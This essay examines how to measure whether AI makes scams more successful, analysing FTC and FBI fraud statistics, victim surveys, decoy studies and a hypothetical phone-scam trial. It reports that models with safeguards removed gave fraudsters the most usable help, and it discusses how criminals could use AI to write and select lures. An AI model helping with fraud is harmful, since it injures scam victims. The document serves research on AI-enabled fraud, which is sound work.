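Official fraud statistics record people losing their own money, an outcome that experiments have to leave out. They also cover millions of cases, so chance hardly affects the totals. If AI had made scams much more successful, these totals should have risen. But agencies count losses and not attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated from their figures alone.

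### Rising losses in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a database of fraud reports called the Consumer Sentinel Network. People can report a fraud whether or not they lost money, and the reports are unverified. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints about internet crime separately but passes some of them to the FTC, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

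The FTC figures below come from the agency's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2023*, *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) and *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The FBI's 2025 figures appear in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

| | Reports | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2023 | 2.57 million | $10.0 billion |
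| FTC, 2024 | 2.60 million | $12.5 billion |
| FTC, 2025 | 3.0 million | $15.9 billion |
| FBI, 2024 | 859,532 | $16.6 billion |
| FBI, 2025 | 1,008,597 | nearly $21 billion |

Reported losses were already rising quickly before chatbots became popular. According to the FTC, they have grown by nearly 430% since 2020, which puts the 2020 total at about $3 billion. They reached nearly $9 billion in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year. Reported losses almost tripled in the two years before ChatGPT and rose by about 80% in the three years after it.

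This is weak evidence about AI in either direction. Something else must have driven the earlier growth, but nobody knows whether that growth would have continued without AI. If it would have slowed, AI could account for much of the later increase.

### Different causes of the same rise

The four factors of yearly harm described earlier determine actual losses, and reported losses also depend on the share of those losses that victims report. In this hypothetical example, each change raises reported losses from $10 million to $12.5 million.

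| | Attempts | Successes per 100,000 | Loss per victim | Share reported | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 billion | 1 | $2,000 | 5% | $200 million |
| More attempts | 12.5 billion | 1 | $2,000 | 5% | $250 million |
| Better attempts | 10 billion | 1.25 | $2,000 | 5% | $250 million |
| Larger losses | 10 billion | 1 | $2,500 | 5% | $250 million |
| More reporting | 10 billion | 1 | $2,000 | 6.25% | $200 million |
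| More but worse attempts | 15 billion | 0.83 | $2,000 | 5% | $250 million |

Someone who sees only the reported total can't tell these cases apart. In the last row, the success rate falls by a sixth while losses rise by a quarter.

Official data can separate the number of reports from the size of the losses. In the FBI's figures for 2025, complaints rose by 17% and the average loss per complaint by about 7%. The rise in complaints could reflect more attempts, better attempts or more reporting.

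Among older Americans, by contrast, total losses grew mainly because individual losses became larger. *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (FTC, 2025) reports that losses among people aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024. The number of reports with a loss rose by only 59%, so the average loss was about 2.5 times as large. Reports of losses above $100,000 rose from 1,136 to 5,125. In 2024 they made up 5% of the age group's loss reports but 68% of the money lost.

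AI could have contributed to the larger losses, for example by helping scammers keep up the long conversations that investment scams require. That would increase the average loss per successful scam without necessarily raising the success rate per attempt. New ways of moving money may also have contributed, since older people's reported losses paid in cryptocurrency rose more than twentyfold over the same period.

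### The jump from 27% to 38%

One official figure, the share of people reporting a fraud who lost money, looks much more like a success rate. According to the FTC's announcement of its 2024 data, this share rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports barely changed. A reader could easily conclude that scams had become about 40% more effective.

However, the denominator is the number of people who filed a report, and almost nobody reports every scam message they ignore. Suppose scammers make a billion attempts and 1 in 100,000 succeeds, producing 10,000 victims. If 5% of the victims file a report and another 1,350 people report failed attempts, 500 of the 1,850 reports, or 27%, involve a loss. That percentage is 27,000 times the true success rate.

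A change in the percentage could still be informative, because the percentage doesn't depend on the number of attempts. If attempts doubled, reports of both kinds would double and the percentage would stay at 27%. If reporting habits stayed the same, the ratio of loss reports to no-loss reports would rise in proportion to the success rate. That ratio rose from 0.37 in 2023 to 0.61 in 2024, which would mean that scams became 1.66 times as successful in a year.

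But a modest change in reporting habits could produce the same result. In the example, the share would also reach 38% if victims' reporting rate rose from 5% to 8.3%, or if 40% fewer people reported failed attempts.

#### A likely change in the records

The FTC's detailed tables suggest that most of the jump comes from how organisations recorded losses. The table gives the share of reports that included a loss.

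| Reports | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All fraud | 27% | 38% |
| Imposter scams | 21% | 22% |
| Investments | 75% | 79% |
| Online shopping and negative reviews | 53% | 76% |
| Travel, vacations and timeshares | 22% | 67% |
| Health care | 7% | 51% |
| First contact by email | 11% | 11% |
| People aged 20–29 | 44% | 44% |
| People aged 70–79 | 25% | 24% |

Imposter scams, in which a scammer poses as a bank, an official or a romantic partner, depend heavily on persuasive messages. If AI had made scams much more persuasive, imposter scams' share of losses should have risen sharply. It rose by one percentage point, while the share for health care rose sevenfold.

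The change in the loss share also depended heavily on whether reports named a contact method, such as email or phone. Calculated from the FTC's tables, the share went from about 30% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 among reports that named one, and from 22% to 47% among reports that didn't. Reports that didn't name one account for more than nine-tenths of the additional loss reports.

Missing information on a complaint form has no effect on how persuasive a scam is. A more likely explanation is that an organisation that forwards complaints in bulk began to include the amounts lost, or that the FTC began to record amounts it had previously omitted. The FTC's announcement doesn't mention either possibility and the published tables can't confirm them, but the tables are hard to reconcile with a general rise in the success of scams.

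The jump also explains less of the increase in losses than the announcement implies. The loss share rose by more than 20 percentage points in five large categories, including health care and travel, but together they contributed about a sixth of the additional $2.5 billion. Investment fraud, where the share rose by only four points, contributed about 42%.

#### Imposter scams in 2025

The newest comparable figure, for 2025, covers only imposter scams, which made up nearly a third of all fraud reports that year. PaymentsJournal, citing the FTC, reports that around 80% of the roughly one million people who reported such a scam lost no money. About 20% therefore lost money, compared with 21% in 2023 and 22% in 2024.

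A steady loss share would be evidence against a large rise in the success rate if the same kinds of people had reported each year. But the FTC (2026) attributes part of a 40% increase in reports of government imposters to mass text messages about unpaid road tolls. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) reports that the agency had also added about 40 new sources of toll-scam reports by summer 2025. Many people who report a fake toll message presumably recognised it before losing money, so these reports would lower the loss share and could hide an increase for other scams.

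The database gained 70 sources in 2025, according to the FTC's winter *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). The newsletter's spring 2026 issue lists more, including the payment company Visa and the bank HSBC. Such companies may mostly forward cases where money has moved, which would again raise the share of reports with a loss.

A change in the mix of scams can also change the overall share of reports that involve a loss, even if no scam becomes more effective. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) sorted 102,054 reports to the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that collects complaints about businesses, into 18 types of scam. Some types reached many people, while others succeeded with a larger share of their targets or took more money from each victim. If 80 out of 100 reports are about imposters and 20 about investments, 33% of them would involve a loss at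 the FTC's 2024 rates for each type. With 60 and 40, the figure would be 45%.

### Losses that nobody reports

Most victims never contact an authority. The FTC cites an analysis of its consumer surveys in which only 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Another study compared the customer records of companies the FTC had sued with the agency's complaint database. On average, about 2.0% of victims had complained in cases with average losses under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with larger average losses.

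The FTC used the second pair of rates to estimate total losses for 2024. Dividing $154 million in small reported losses by 2.0% and $12.6 billion in larger ones by 6.7% gives about $196 billion. None of the cases in the study had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the reporting rate for the largest losses is a guess. If everyone who lost at least $10,000 filed a report, the total falls to $31.3 billion.

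This sixfold range wouldn't matter for measuring change if reporting rates stayed constant. But if the reporting rate for larger losses rose from 6.7% to 8.4%, that alone would increase the reported total by about 25%, as much as it rose in 2024. Reporting rates can change for ordinary reasons. The FTC cites a study by two economists who found that making its reporting website easier to use substantially increased the number of reports.

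### Victim surveys

A survey of randomly chosen people includes victims who never complained, so changes in how often victims report fraud affect it less. However, a few extreme answers can dominate its estimate of money lost, as Florêncio and Herley argued in 2011.

If a survey of 1,000 people is used to estimate fraud losses among 260 million American adults, each respondent represents 260,000 people. One respondent who reports losing $50,000 adds $13 billion to the national estimate, more than all the losses in the FTC's 2024 data book. If that person really lost $5,000 and typed an extra zero, $11.7 billion of the estimate comes from the typo. Errors in the other direction can't cancel this out, because reported losses can't fall below zero. If this year's survey contained one such answer and last year's had none, the estimate would rise sharply even if actual losses hadn't changed.

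A single wrong answer distorts a count of victims much less than a total of dollars lost, but because victims are rare, even a low rate of false reports can distort the count. If 1% of people lose money to a scam in a year and 0.5% of everyone else wrongly say they did, about a third of the people counted as victims lost nothing. If the true number of victims then doubled, the survey would show an increase of only about 67%.

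A survey also needs to be large. Detecting a rise in victims from 1% to 1.25% of the population takes about 28,000 respondents in each year, by the formula given earlier. Such a rise wouldn't show that a larger share of attempts succeeded, because there may have been more attempts. The survey could ask people how many scams had targeted them, but they wouldn't know about messages that a filter had blocked and would have forgotten many of the rest.

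Surveys and complaints also tend to cover different frauds. In a 2017 FTC survey, the median loss was $100 and three-quarters of victims lost no more than $250. A survey can measure such common, small losses fairly well, but it would capture very few of the rare six-figure losses that make up much of the reported total.

### Scam messages on Reddit

Loss data don't include the number of scam attempts, but the scam messages people post online provide some information about it. For *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026) collected screenshots from four Reddit forums about scams and extracted 175,430 message exchanges from June 2020 to December 2025. More than half, 98,584, date from 2025.

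Scams that try to start a conversation grew by about 100% a year, compared with 57% for scams that rely on a link. The economic models described earlier predict this pattern if AI makes conversation cheaper. But criminals had expanded the compounds where trafficked workers write to victims by hand, which would produce the same pattern without AI.

Lu and colleagues caution that the overall rise may reflect both more scams and more reporting. Their data collection may also exaggerate the rise. About 29% of the links they gathered no longer led to a usable image, and old links are more likely to be broken, so the early years may be undercounted. Two of the four forums are for scam-baiters, who answer scammers on purpose. If those forums grew faster than the others, conversational scams would appear to grow faster too.

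Even a complete count of scam messages would not give their success rate, because the data do not record how many people received each message or how many of them paid.

### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI has the most direct official figures on AI. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, 22,364 complaints in 2025 contained references to AI, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and about 4.3% of all losses.

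The average loss in these complaints was about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. The full set includes many crimes that aren't scams, such as data breaches, so this gap doesn't show that AI makes scams twice as lucrative. The roughly 453,000 complaints that the FBI classes as cyber-enabled fraud had an average loss of about $39,100, almost the same as for the complaints that mention AI. Neither comparison measures a success rate, because most failed attempts are missing from the data.

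Whether a complaint mentions AI is also a poor indicator of whether the scammer used it. Most people can't tell whether AI wrote a text message, so a count of complaints that mention AI will miss many AI-assisted scams. It may also wrongly include scams that didn't use AI. The FTC has taken action against companies that exaggerated how much customers could earn with their AI products. A victim of a fake "AI trading" scheme would naturally mention AI, even if people wrote every message.

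Larger estimates can have the same problems. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that online scams and crimes caused $148.2 billion in losses in 2025 and that AI-enabled fraud caused $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the corresponding FBI figure, and so is the group's estimate for cryptocurrency, so the group probably multiplied the FBI's figures by a constant. If so, the $6.3 billion would be based on the same 22,364 complaints, and the group's estimate that total losses rose by 25.8% would only repeat the growth in the FBI's total.

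Some reports attribute a trend to AI mainly because the two coincide. Fraud.org's *Top Ten Scams of 2025* (2026) analyses 1,376 complaints and suggests that growing use of AI is one likely cause of a surge in phishing. Phishing's share of the complaints rose by 85.6% in a year, and the median loss rose from $1,000 to $2,060. These figures could also have resulted from phishers sending more messages, or from people filing fewer complaints about other frauds.

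### How many scammers use AI

Researchers can also run malicious emails through software that estimates whether AI wrote them, and measure how the share flagged as AI-written changes over time. This can show how quickly criminals adopt AI, but not that AI raises their success rate, because they might use it just to save time.

Estimating efficacy uplift from such data requires AI's share of successful attempts as well as its share of all attempts:

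uplift ratio = [v / (1 − v)] / [a / (1 − a)]

Here a is the share of attempts that use AI, and v is the share of successes that come from those attempts. If AI wrote 40% of the messages sent and 57% of those that led to a loss, the ratio is 2. If it wrote 40% of both, the ratio is 1, no matter how quickly AI use grew to 40%.

Both shares must come from the same kind of scam and the same period, and the detection software must work equally well on both sets of messages. Emails caught by a spam filter are a particularly poor basis for estimating either share, because they exclude the emails that reached people. Using the FBI's 2.2% as v in the formula would also be a mistake, because it measures how often people mention AI.

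Analysts can also trace cryptocurrency payments to find scam gangs that have paid sellers of AI tools, and compare these gangs' takings with those of other gangs. But richer gangs can buy more tools of every kind, so the gangs that bought AI tools could have higher takings even if AI had no effect.

| | Gangs that buy AI tools | Gangs that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Large gangs, taking $3 million a year each | 60 | 40 |
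| Small gangs, taking $500,000 a year each | 90 | 810 |
| Average takings per gang | $1.5 million | $618,000 |

The gangs that buy AI tools take in 2.4 times as much on average as the other gangs, only because more of them are large. Comparing gangs of similar size would remove the difference in this example. In real data, the gangs that buy AI tools may also have more skilled staff, better lists of targets or easier ways to cash out, which payment data doesn't show. Even if AI increased a gang's takings, the increase could come from more attempts or larger losses per victim instead of a higher success rate.

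AI companies' reports on misuse, such as those from OpenAI described earlier, cover only the accounts the companies catch. If a company bans twice as many scammers as the year before, there may be twice as many scammers, or the company may have become better at detecting them.

The companies also can't see criminals who run downloaded models on their own computers. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, models with their safeguards removed gave fraudsters the most usable help, so the scammers who benefit most from AI may be missing from these reports. A fall in the number of banned accounts could mean that fewer scammers use AI, or that they have moved to models that no company monitors.

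## Designs that could detect a change in a rare rate

Directly measuring how AI changes the chance that an attempt ends in a loss would take millions of attempts and real victims. Researchers can use fewer attempts, or harmless ones, but they then have to rely on assumptions that may be wrong.

### Predicting losses from earlier behaviour

A fraud study could measure clicks instead of financial losses, just as cancer researchers sometimes measure tumour size because waiting for deaths takes too long. Under a condition that the statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989, the treatment a person received must give no further information about the outcome once this substitute measure, called a surrogate end point, is known. People who click on an AI-written lure must therefore be exactly as likely to lose money as people who click on a human-written one.

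Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction, using two sets of data. For fraud, one could be a bank's records of what visitors to phishing pages did and which of them lost money. From these, researchers estimate the surrogate index:

index(s, x) = average loss among people with behaviour s and background x

The other dataset comes from an experiment that records how people respond to AI and human lures but not whether they lose money. The estimated effect of AI is the difference in average index between the two groups.

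In the parcel scam described earlier, 1,800 people clicked, 90 gave card details and 10 lost money. If an AI-written lure got 3,600 clicks but only 108 sets of card details, an index based only on clicks would predict 20 victims, and one based on card details would predict 12. The lower figure is more credible because fewer steps remain after people give card details at which the two groups could differ. Athey and colleagues give the similar example of a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. Adding the time people spend on the website to the index reduces the error.

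They tested the method on a Californian job-training programme already known to have raised employment by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. An index that used only the first three months of data predicted 1.1 points, while one that used 18 months predicted 6.1. Assuming that the average effect in the first 18 months would last gave 11.7.

Fraud researchers would find it harder to check their predictions, because they can't test whether Prentice's condition holds unless they observe both the type of lure and the loss for the same people. For example, an AI that kept talking to victims after they gave their card details could persuade more of them to ignore a bank's warning, and the index would miss the resulting losses.

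The method also assumes that the same behaviour leads to the same losses in both datasets. Participants who suspect a test may type in fake card numbers, whereas the people in the bank's records typed in real ones.

A surrogate can even indicate the wrong direction of an effect. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death, but increased deaths. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that this can happen even in randomised trials, because an unmeasured factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Similarly, a polished lure could raise clicks but lower payments if it attracted curious people and put off credulous ones.

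Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have predicted long-term results in several studies. For fraud, the library would need some trials that measured payments, or something very close to them, as well as clicks.

### Measuring one stage at a time

Researchers can also study each stage of the conversion funnel separately and multiply the results. If r₁ to r₅ are the ratios by which AI changes the share of people who pass each stage, then

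log R = log r₁ + log r₂ + log r₃ + log r₄ + log r₅

where R is the overall uplift ratio. If the studies are independent, the squares of their standard errors on the logarithmic scale also add up.

The table uses the earlier parcel scam example, in which AI raises every share by 58%, for a tenfold rise overall. Each study is large enough that its ratio has a standard error of 0.1 on the log scale, or roughly 10%.

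| Stage | Without AI | With AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 30% | 47.5% | 340 |
| Seen | 30% | 47.5% | 340 |
| Clicked | 2% | 3.2% | 8,000 |
| Card details given | 5% | 7.9% | 3,100 |
| Money lost | 11.1% | 17.6% | 1,300 |

The combined standard error is √5 × 0.1, or 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval for the tenfold rise runs from 6.5 to 15.5. Together, the five studies need about 13,000 people per arm. A single study of the whole funnel would need 2.2 million attempts per arm for the same precision.

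Chance errors partly cancel in this calculation, but biases shared by all the studies compound. If every study overstates its ratio by 10%, the product is 61% too high.

This design needs fewer people because it starts them partway down the funnel. The 3,100 people in the card-details study should be people who clicked, but finding that many with ordinary parcel texts would take 1.7 million messages. Researchers would probably recruit volunteers instead and send them straight to the payment page. Those volunteers may behave differently from people who got there by falling for a text.

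In the extreme case mentioned earlier, AI doubles the clicks but none of the extra people would pay. A study of clicks finds a ratio of 2. A separate study shows volunteers the payment page and finds that AI makes no difference there. Multiplying the two results predicts 20 victims instead of 10, but there are still 10, because the share of clickers who give card details has fallen from 5% to 2.5%. The payment-page study would have found this fall only if its participants had clicked on the same lures.

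Computer simulations can avoid this problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers. At each stage, the method keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme answers and generates similar prompts for the next stage. It then multiplies together the shares of prompts that pass each stage, and needs as few as 200 evaluations. Fraud researchers can't use this method on people because they can't generate more people like the ones who clicked.

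### Testing the people most at risk

A study needs fewer participants if it concentrates on people who are more likely to become victims. Suppose 50 in 100,000 attempts succeed against 1% of the population and 0.5 in 100,000 succeed against everyone else, for an average of about 1 in 100,000. Detecting a doubling of the success rate takes 47,000 attempts per arm in the high-risk group, compared with 2.4 million in the whole population.

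The researchers then have to reweight the result:

R = w × R(high risk) + (1 − w) × R(everyone else)

Here w is the high-risk group's share of victims without AI, which is about half in this example. If AI doubles the success rate in the high-risk group and changes nothing for everyone else, the overall ratio is 1.5. If it also raises everyone else's rate tenfold, the overall ratio is 6. The study can't distinguish these cases because it didn't test everyone else. AI may well have its largest effect on people who used to recognise scams easily.

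Researchers who study language models use a similar technique called importance sampling. They make rare harmful outputs more common in the sample, then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), this gave reliable estimates with 1,000 samples instead of 10,000. The correction works because the researchers know how much more likely they made each output. Fraud researchers would instead have to estimate w from data on past victims, many of whom never report their losses.

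Scammers concentrate on susceptible people too. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who answer a scam's innocuous opening message are probably more vulnerable than average. Researchers could also select participants by who replies to such a message, but they would be singling out vulnerable people for further deception.

### Many lures, few recipients

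Spreading attempts over many lures reduces the clustering problem described earlier, and this matters because click rates vary widely between lures. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists an experiment in which 7,225 students received one of eight types of phishing email. A threat about course registration got clicks from 37.3% of its recipients, against 13.3% across all eight types. If AI had written only that email and people had written the rest, AI would have looked nearly three times as effective as the average. Another experiment in the same review divided 2,624 students among 64 conditions, or about 41 students per condition.

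An average over many lures is useful if criminals use a similar mixture, but a criminal can try many lures and send the best one to a million people. Suppose the logarithms of lures' success rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a lure one standard deviation above the middle succeeds 2.7 times as often as a typical one. The best of 10 lures is typically 1.5 standard deviations above the middle, and the best of 1,000 is typically 3.2. A criminal who used AI to write 1,000 lures instead of 10 could find one that succeeds about 5.5 times as often as the best of 10, even if AI's lures were no better on average.

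The criminal would first have to find the best lure, which takes an enormous number of messages at a success rate of 1 in 100,000. Criminals may therefore choose by clicks and make the same mistakes as researchers. A study could copy this process by having both arms test their lures on a small group and then send only the most successful ones to everyone else.

### Extrapolating from the best lures

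AI researchers have a method for predicting rare results from a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to know whether a model that refused every harmful request in a test would comply with one after release, when it receives far more requests. For each request, they estimate p, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, there is approximately a straight-line relationship:

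log(1/n) = a × ψₙ + b

Here ψₙ is the score that one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

For fraud, each lure would take the place of a request, and p would be the chance that the lure defrauds a recipient. Jones and colleagues can often read p directly from the model's calculations, or repeat a request hundreds of times. But to estimate a p of around 1 in 100,000, a fraud researcher would need a separate group of hundreds of thousands of recipients for each lure. Sending a lure to the same people repeatedly wouldn't help because they would remember it.

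Using clicks makes p easier to measure but introduces another error. Suppose 100 lures all have a true click rate of 4%, and each goes to 100 people. The lure with the most clicks will typically get 9 or 10 by chance. Extending a line through the ten highest results would then wrongly predict that much better lures exist.

The method also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Criminals change their lures when people stop responding, and people become warier when they hear about a scam. The method can't show how many people would pay. It is more suitable for an earlier step, such as forecasting how often a model will agree to help with fraud if it receives a million requests.

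### Data that providers hold

Email providers and phone companies see millions of attempts, including the ones they block, while banks see money leaving accounts. To measure success per attempt, researchers would have to link the two sets of records, for example by using coded customer identifiers and having the companies share only totals.

The link would be incomplete. If a partner bank serves 10% of the recipients and recognises half of their losses as fraud, the researchers see one victim in 20. They then need 20 times as many attempts, which means 2.1 million per arm to detect a tenfold rise from a rate of 1 in 100,000 and 47 million per arm to detect a doubling. Both numbers are small for a large provider.

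A harder problem is identifying which attempts used AI. Suppose half of all scam messages are AI-written and succeed ten times as often as the rest, but the detection software mislabels 20% of each kind. The messages labelled as AI-written will appear only 2.9 times as successful as the others. Even perfect labels wouldn't remove the differences between criminals who use AI and those who don't.

A provider could run an experiment without sending any scams by blocking a random half of the suspicious-looking messages it would normally deliver. The difference in later losses between the two groups of recipients would show how many losses the delivered messages caused. Doing this separately for messages that look AI-written and messages that don't would give the ratio of harm per message between the two kinds. That ratio would still mix the effect of AI with the skill of the people who use it,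 and the experiment would block some legitimate messages.

### Outages, releases and bans

An outage at an AI company cuts many scammers off from its models at once, for reasons unrelated to fraud. If AI makes their attempts more successful, the success rate should fall during the outage and recover afterwards.

Suppose a type of fraud normally has 100 victims a day, and a fifth of the attempts use a chatbot that doubles their success rate. If the chatbot fails for six hours and the scammers carry on without it, the expected number of victims in that period falls from 25 to about 21. Detecting the change reliably would take about 21 such outages, with comparison periods of the same length. Scammers may also wait for the chatbot to return or switch to another one, so the analyst has to count attempts as well as victims. Losses can occur days after the first contact, so the analyst also has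 to date each loss by when the first message arrived.

New models provide a longer period to study, but criminals adopt them gradually and much else changes in the meantime, so a comparison group helps. If a new model writes much better Norwegian but only slightly better English, fraud in Norwegian should change more. Suppose the success rate rises from 1 to 1.8 in 100,000 in Norwegian and from 1 to 1.2 in English. Dividing the 1.8-fold rise by the 1.2-fold rise gives an uplift ratio of 1.5. With 10 million attempts in each language before and after the release, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.05 to 2.15. The comparison assumes that the two rates would otherwise have changed in proportion, which would be wrong if the better Norwegian also attracted more skilled scammers to target Norway.

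When an AI company bans a scam group's accounts, a platform that can still see the group's messages could compare the group's success rate before and after the ban. But the group may switch to another model, and AI companies may mainly catch careless groups. Banning some groups at randomly chosen later dates would give a cleaner comparison, but the company would knowingly let those groups continue until then.

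### Decoys that talk to scammers

Language models can now do the scam-baiting that volunteers used to do by hand. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analysed five months of emails from a system that wrote to 2,638 addresses used by scammers. ChatGPT drafted the replies, and a person approved each one before it went out.

Scammers answered in 1,285 cases, and about half of the addresses that didn't reply were already inactive. In 466 cases, the scammer revealed an account for receiving victims' money. (A later passage gives 1,599 conversations and 509 disclosures.) Scammers sent 9,320 messages, or 7.3 per conversation and 20 per disclosed account. The average conversation lasted 10.6 days.

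These results measure the effort that scammers put into each target, which is very hard to observe in other ways. They don't measure how often scams succeed, because the decoys were trying to look like willing victims. If each message takes three minutes, 7.3 messages take 22 minutes, which costs $2.00 at the Russian wage used earlier. Repeating the study every few months would show whether scammers were sending more messages per target or replying faster. It wouldn't show how long they spent writing, because a reply that arrives after the median delay of 3.3 hours may have taken ten seconds to write.

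Other decoys wait for scammers to contact them. Spokoyny and colleagues created 37 fictional people with randomly balanced ages and genders, whose social media accounts repost and like posts until a scammer makes contact. Because the number of decoys is known, researchers could use such a panel to measure attempts per person per month, which loss statistics don't show. The count would be misleading if scammers learned to recognise the decoys or if platforms changed how they suggest accounts to strangers.

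Scammers themselves may not know how many attempts they make. Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026), in *Anansi*, contacted 7,028 phone numbers from job scams and got replies from 1,901. The scammers readily talked to people they had never messaged, which suggests that they don't track their recipients. The researchers also found 354 cryptocurrency wallets with an estimated $12.3 million in losses, but they had no count of attempts to divide the losses by.

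Decoy studies should estimate cost as well as speed. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) simulates a scammer who has 50 accounts for receiving money. Contacting more people per day only made the campaign finish sooner, while lower costs per message let the scammer process more victims before the accounts ran out. The speed result follows largely from the fixed number of accounts, but real scammers face a similar limit if they can't easily replace theirs.

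### A protocol for detecting a tenfold rise

The following hypothetical trial could detect whether AI raises the success rate of a parcel scam from 1 to 10 in 100,000. A phone company invites customers to receive up to three simulated scam messages over the next year, without saying when. It leaves its filters on and records what they block.

#### End points

The main outcome is an attempted payment, meaning the recipient presses "pay" on a test page. The page takes no money, stores no card details and immediately displays an explanation of the test. The researchers also record delivery, clicks and visits to the payment page. A partner bank uses real cases to estimate what share of attempted payments become losses, with a separate estimate for AI-assisted scams where it can identify them.

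#### Arms and lures

The trial has the three arms that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. For the first two, 200 writers get the same task and the same collection of real scam texts, and a randomly chosen half also get access to AI.

| Arm | Lures | Maximum attempts | Expected payments at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers without AI | 1,000 from 100 people | 300,000 | 3 |
| Writers with AI | 1,000 from 100 people | 300,000 | 30 |
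| AI alone | 1,000 from several models | 300,000 | 30 if it does as well |

Each of 300,000 customers gets one message from each of the three arms, in random order and several weeks apart. The total of 900,000 messages is well below the 2.47 million simulated attacks that Pistachio sent in a year. No lure goes to more than 300 people, so one unusually effective lure can't determine the result.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version and checking whether the control group secretly uses AI. If a chatbot wrote 10% of the control group's lures, a true tenfold rise in the success rate would appear as a 5.3-fold rise.

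#### Sample and stopping rule

The main comparison is between writers with and without AI. It ends when these two arms have produced 18 attempted payments in total, or when each has reached 300,000 attempts. Nobody looks at how the payments divide between the arms before then. Fifteen payments would give about 95% power to detect a tenfold rise, and the other three allow for differences between writers. If the assumed rates are right, the trial will reach 18 payments after about 164,000 attempts per arm.

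Counting payments instead of attempts protects the trial against a wrong guess about the baseline. The trial ends early if volunteers are more susceptible than expected, but if they are much warier, it may reach the maximum with too few payments to draw a conclusion.

#### Analysis

A split of 14 to 4 or more uneven is significant at the 5% level by the exact test described earlier. At the stricter 0.5% level, the split must be at least 16 to 2, and the power falls to about 78%. The final analysis should shuffle writers between the arms rather than individual payments, because lures by the same writer may be similar.

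A tenfold rise would typically produce a split of about 16 payments to 2. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would then run from 1.9 to about 70, so the trial could show that AI helps but not by how much. If AI had no effect, the trial would probably reach its maximum with about six payments. A split of three and three would give an interval from 0.13 to 7.5, which excludes a tenfold rise but not a doubling.

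#### Ethical limits

Customers can leave at any time, and the company excludes people who have recently lost money to fraud. An independent board can stop the trial if participants become distressed or criminals start copying the messages. The researchers publish success rates but not the lures. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep the plans for such studies in a secure register, so that reviewers can check them without making harmful methods public.

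These protections make the trial less realistic. Participants know that a fake scam may arrive, which could bias the ratio in either direction, as in the university trials.

#### Attempts and cost

The researchers record the time and computing costs spent on every lure, including the ones that writers discard. They then compare how many victims the same budget would produce with and without AI. Suppose an attempt costs 1 cent without AI and half a cent with it. For $1,000, a scammer could make 100,000 attempts without AI and expect one victim, or 200,000 with AI and expect 20. The higher success rate accounts for a factor of ten in that increase, and the lower cost for a factor of two.

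Half of the writers in each arm should be novices. Anterola and colleagues separate the success rate of the additional attempts that AI makes possible from the rate for all attackers, because newcomers may fail more often than experienced criminals. Eighteen payments are too few to compare the two groups' success rates, but the trial can measure how much time each group saves.

A panel of 1,000 decoy phone numbers would show whether criminals are sending more messages. If each number received two scam texts a month, the panel could detect a rise of about 9% from one month to the next, provided the texts arrived independently. One campaign would probably reach many of the numbers, so researchers should count campaigns as well as texts.
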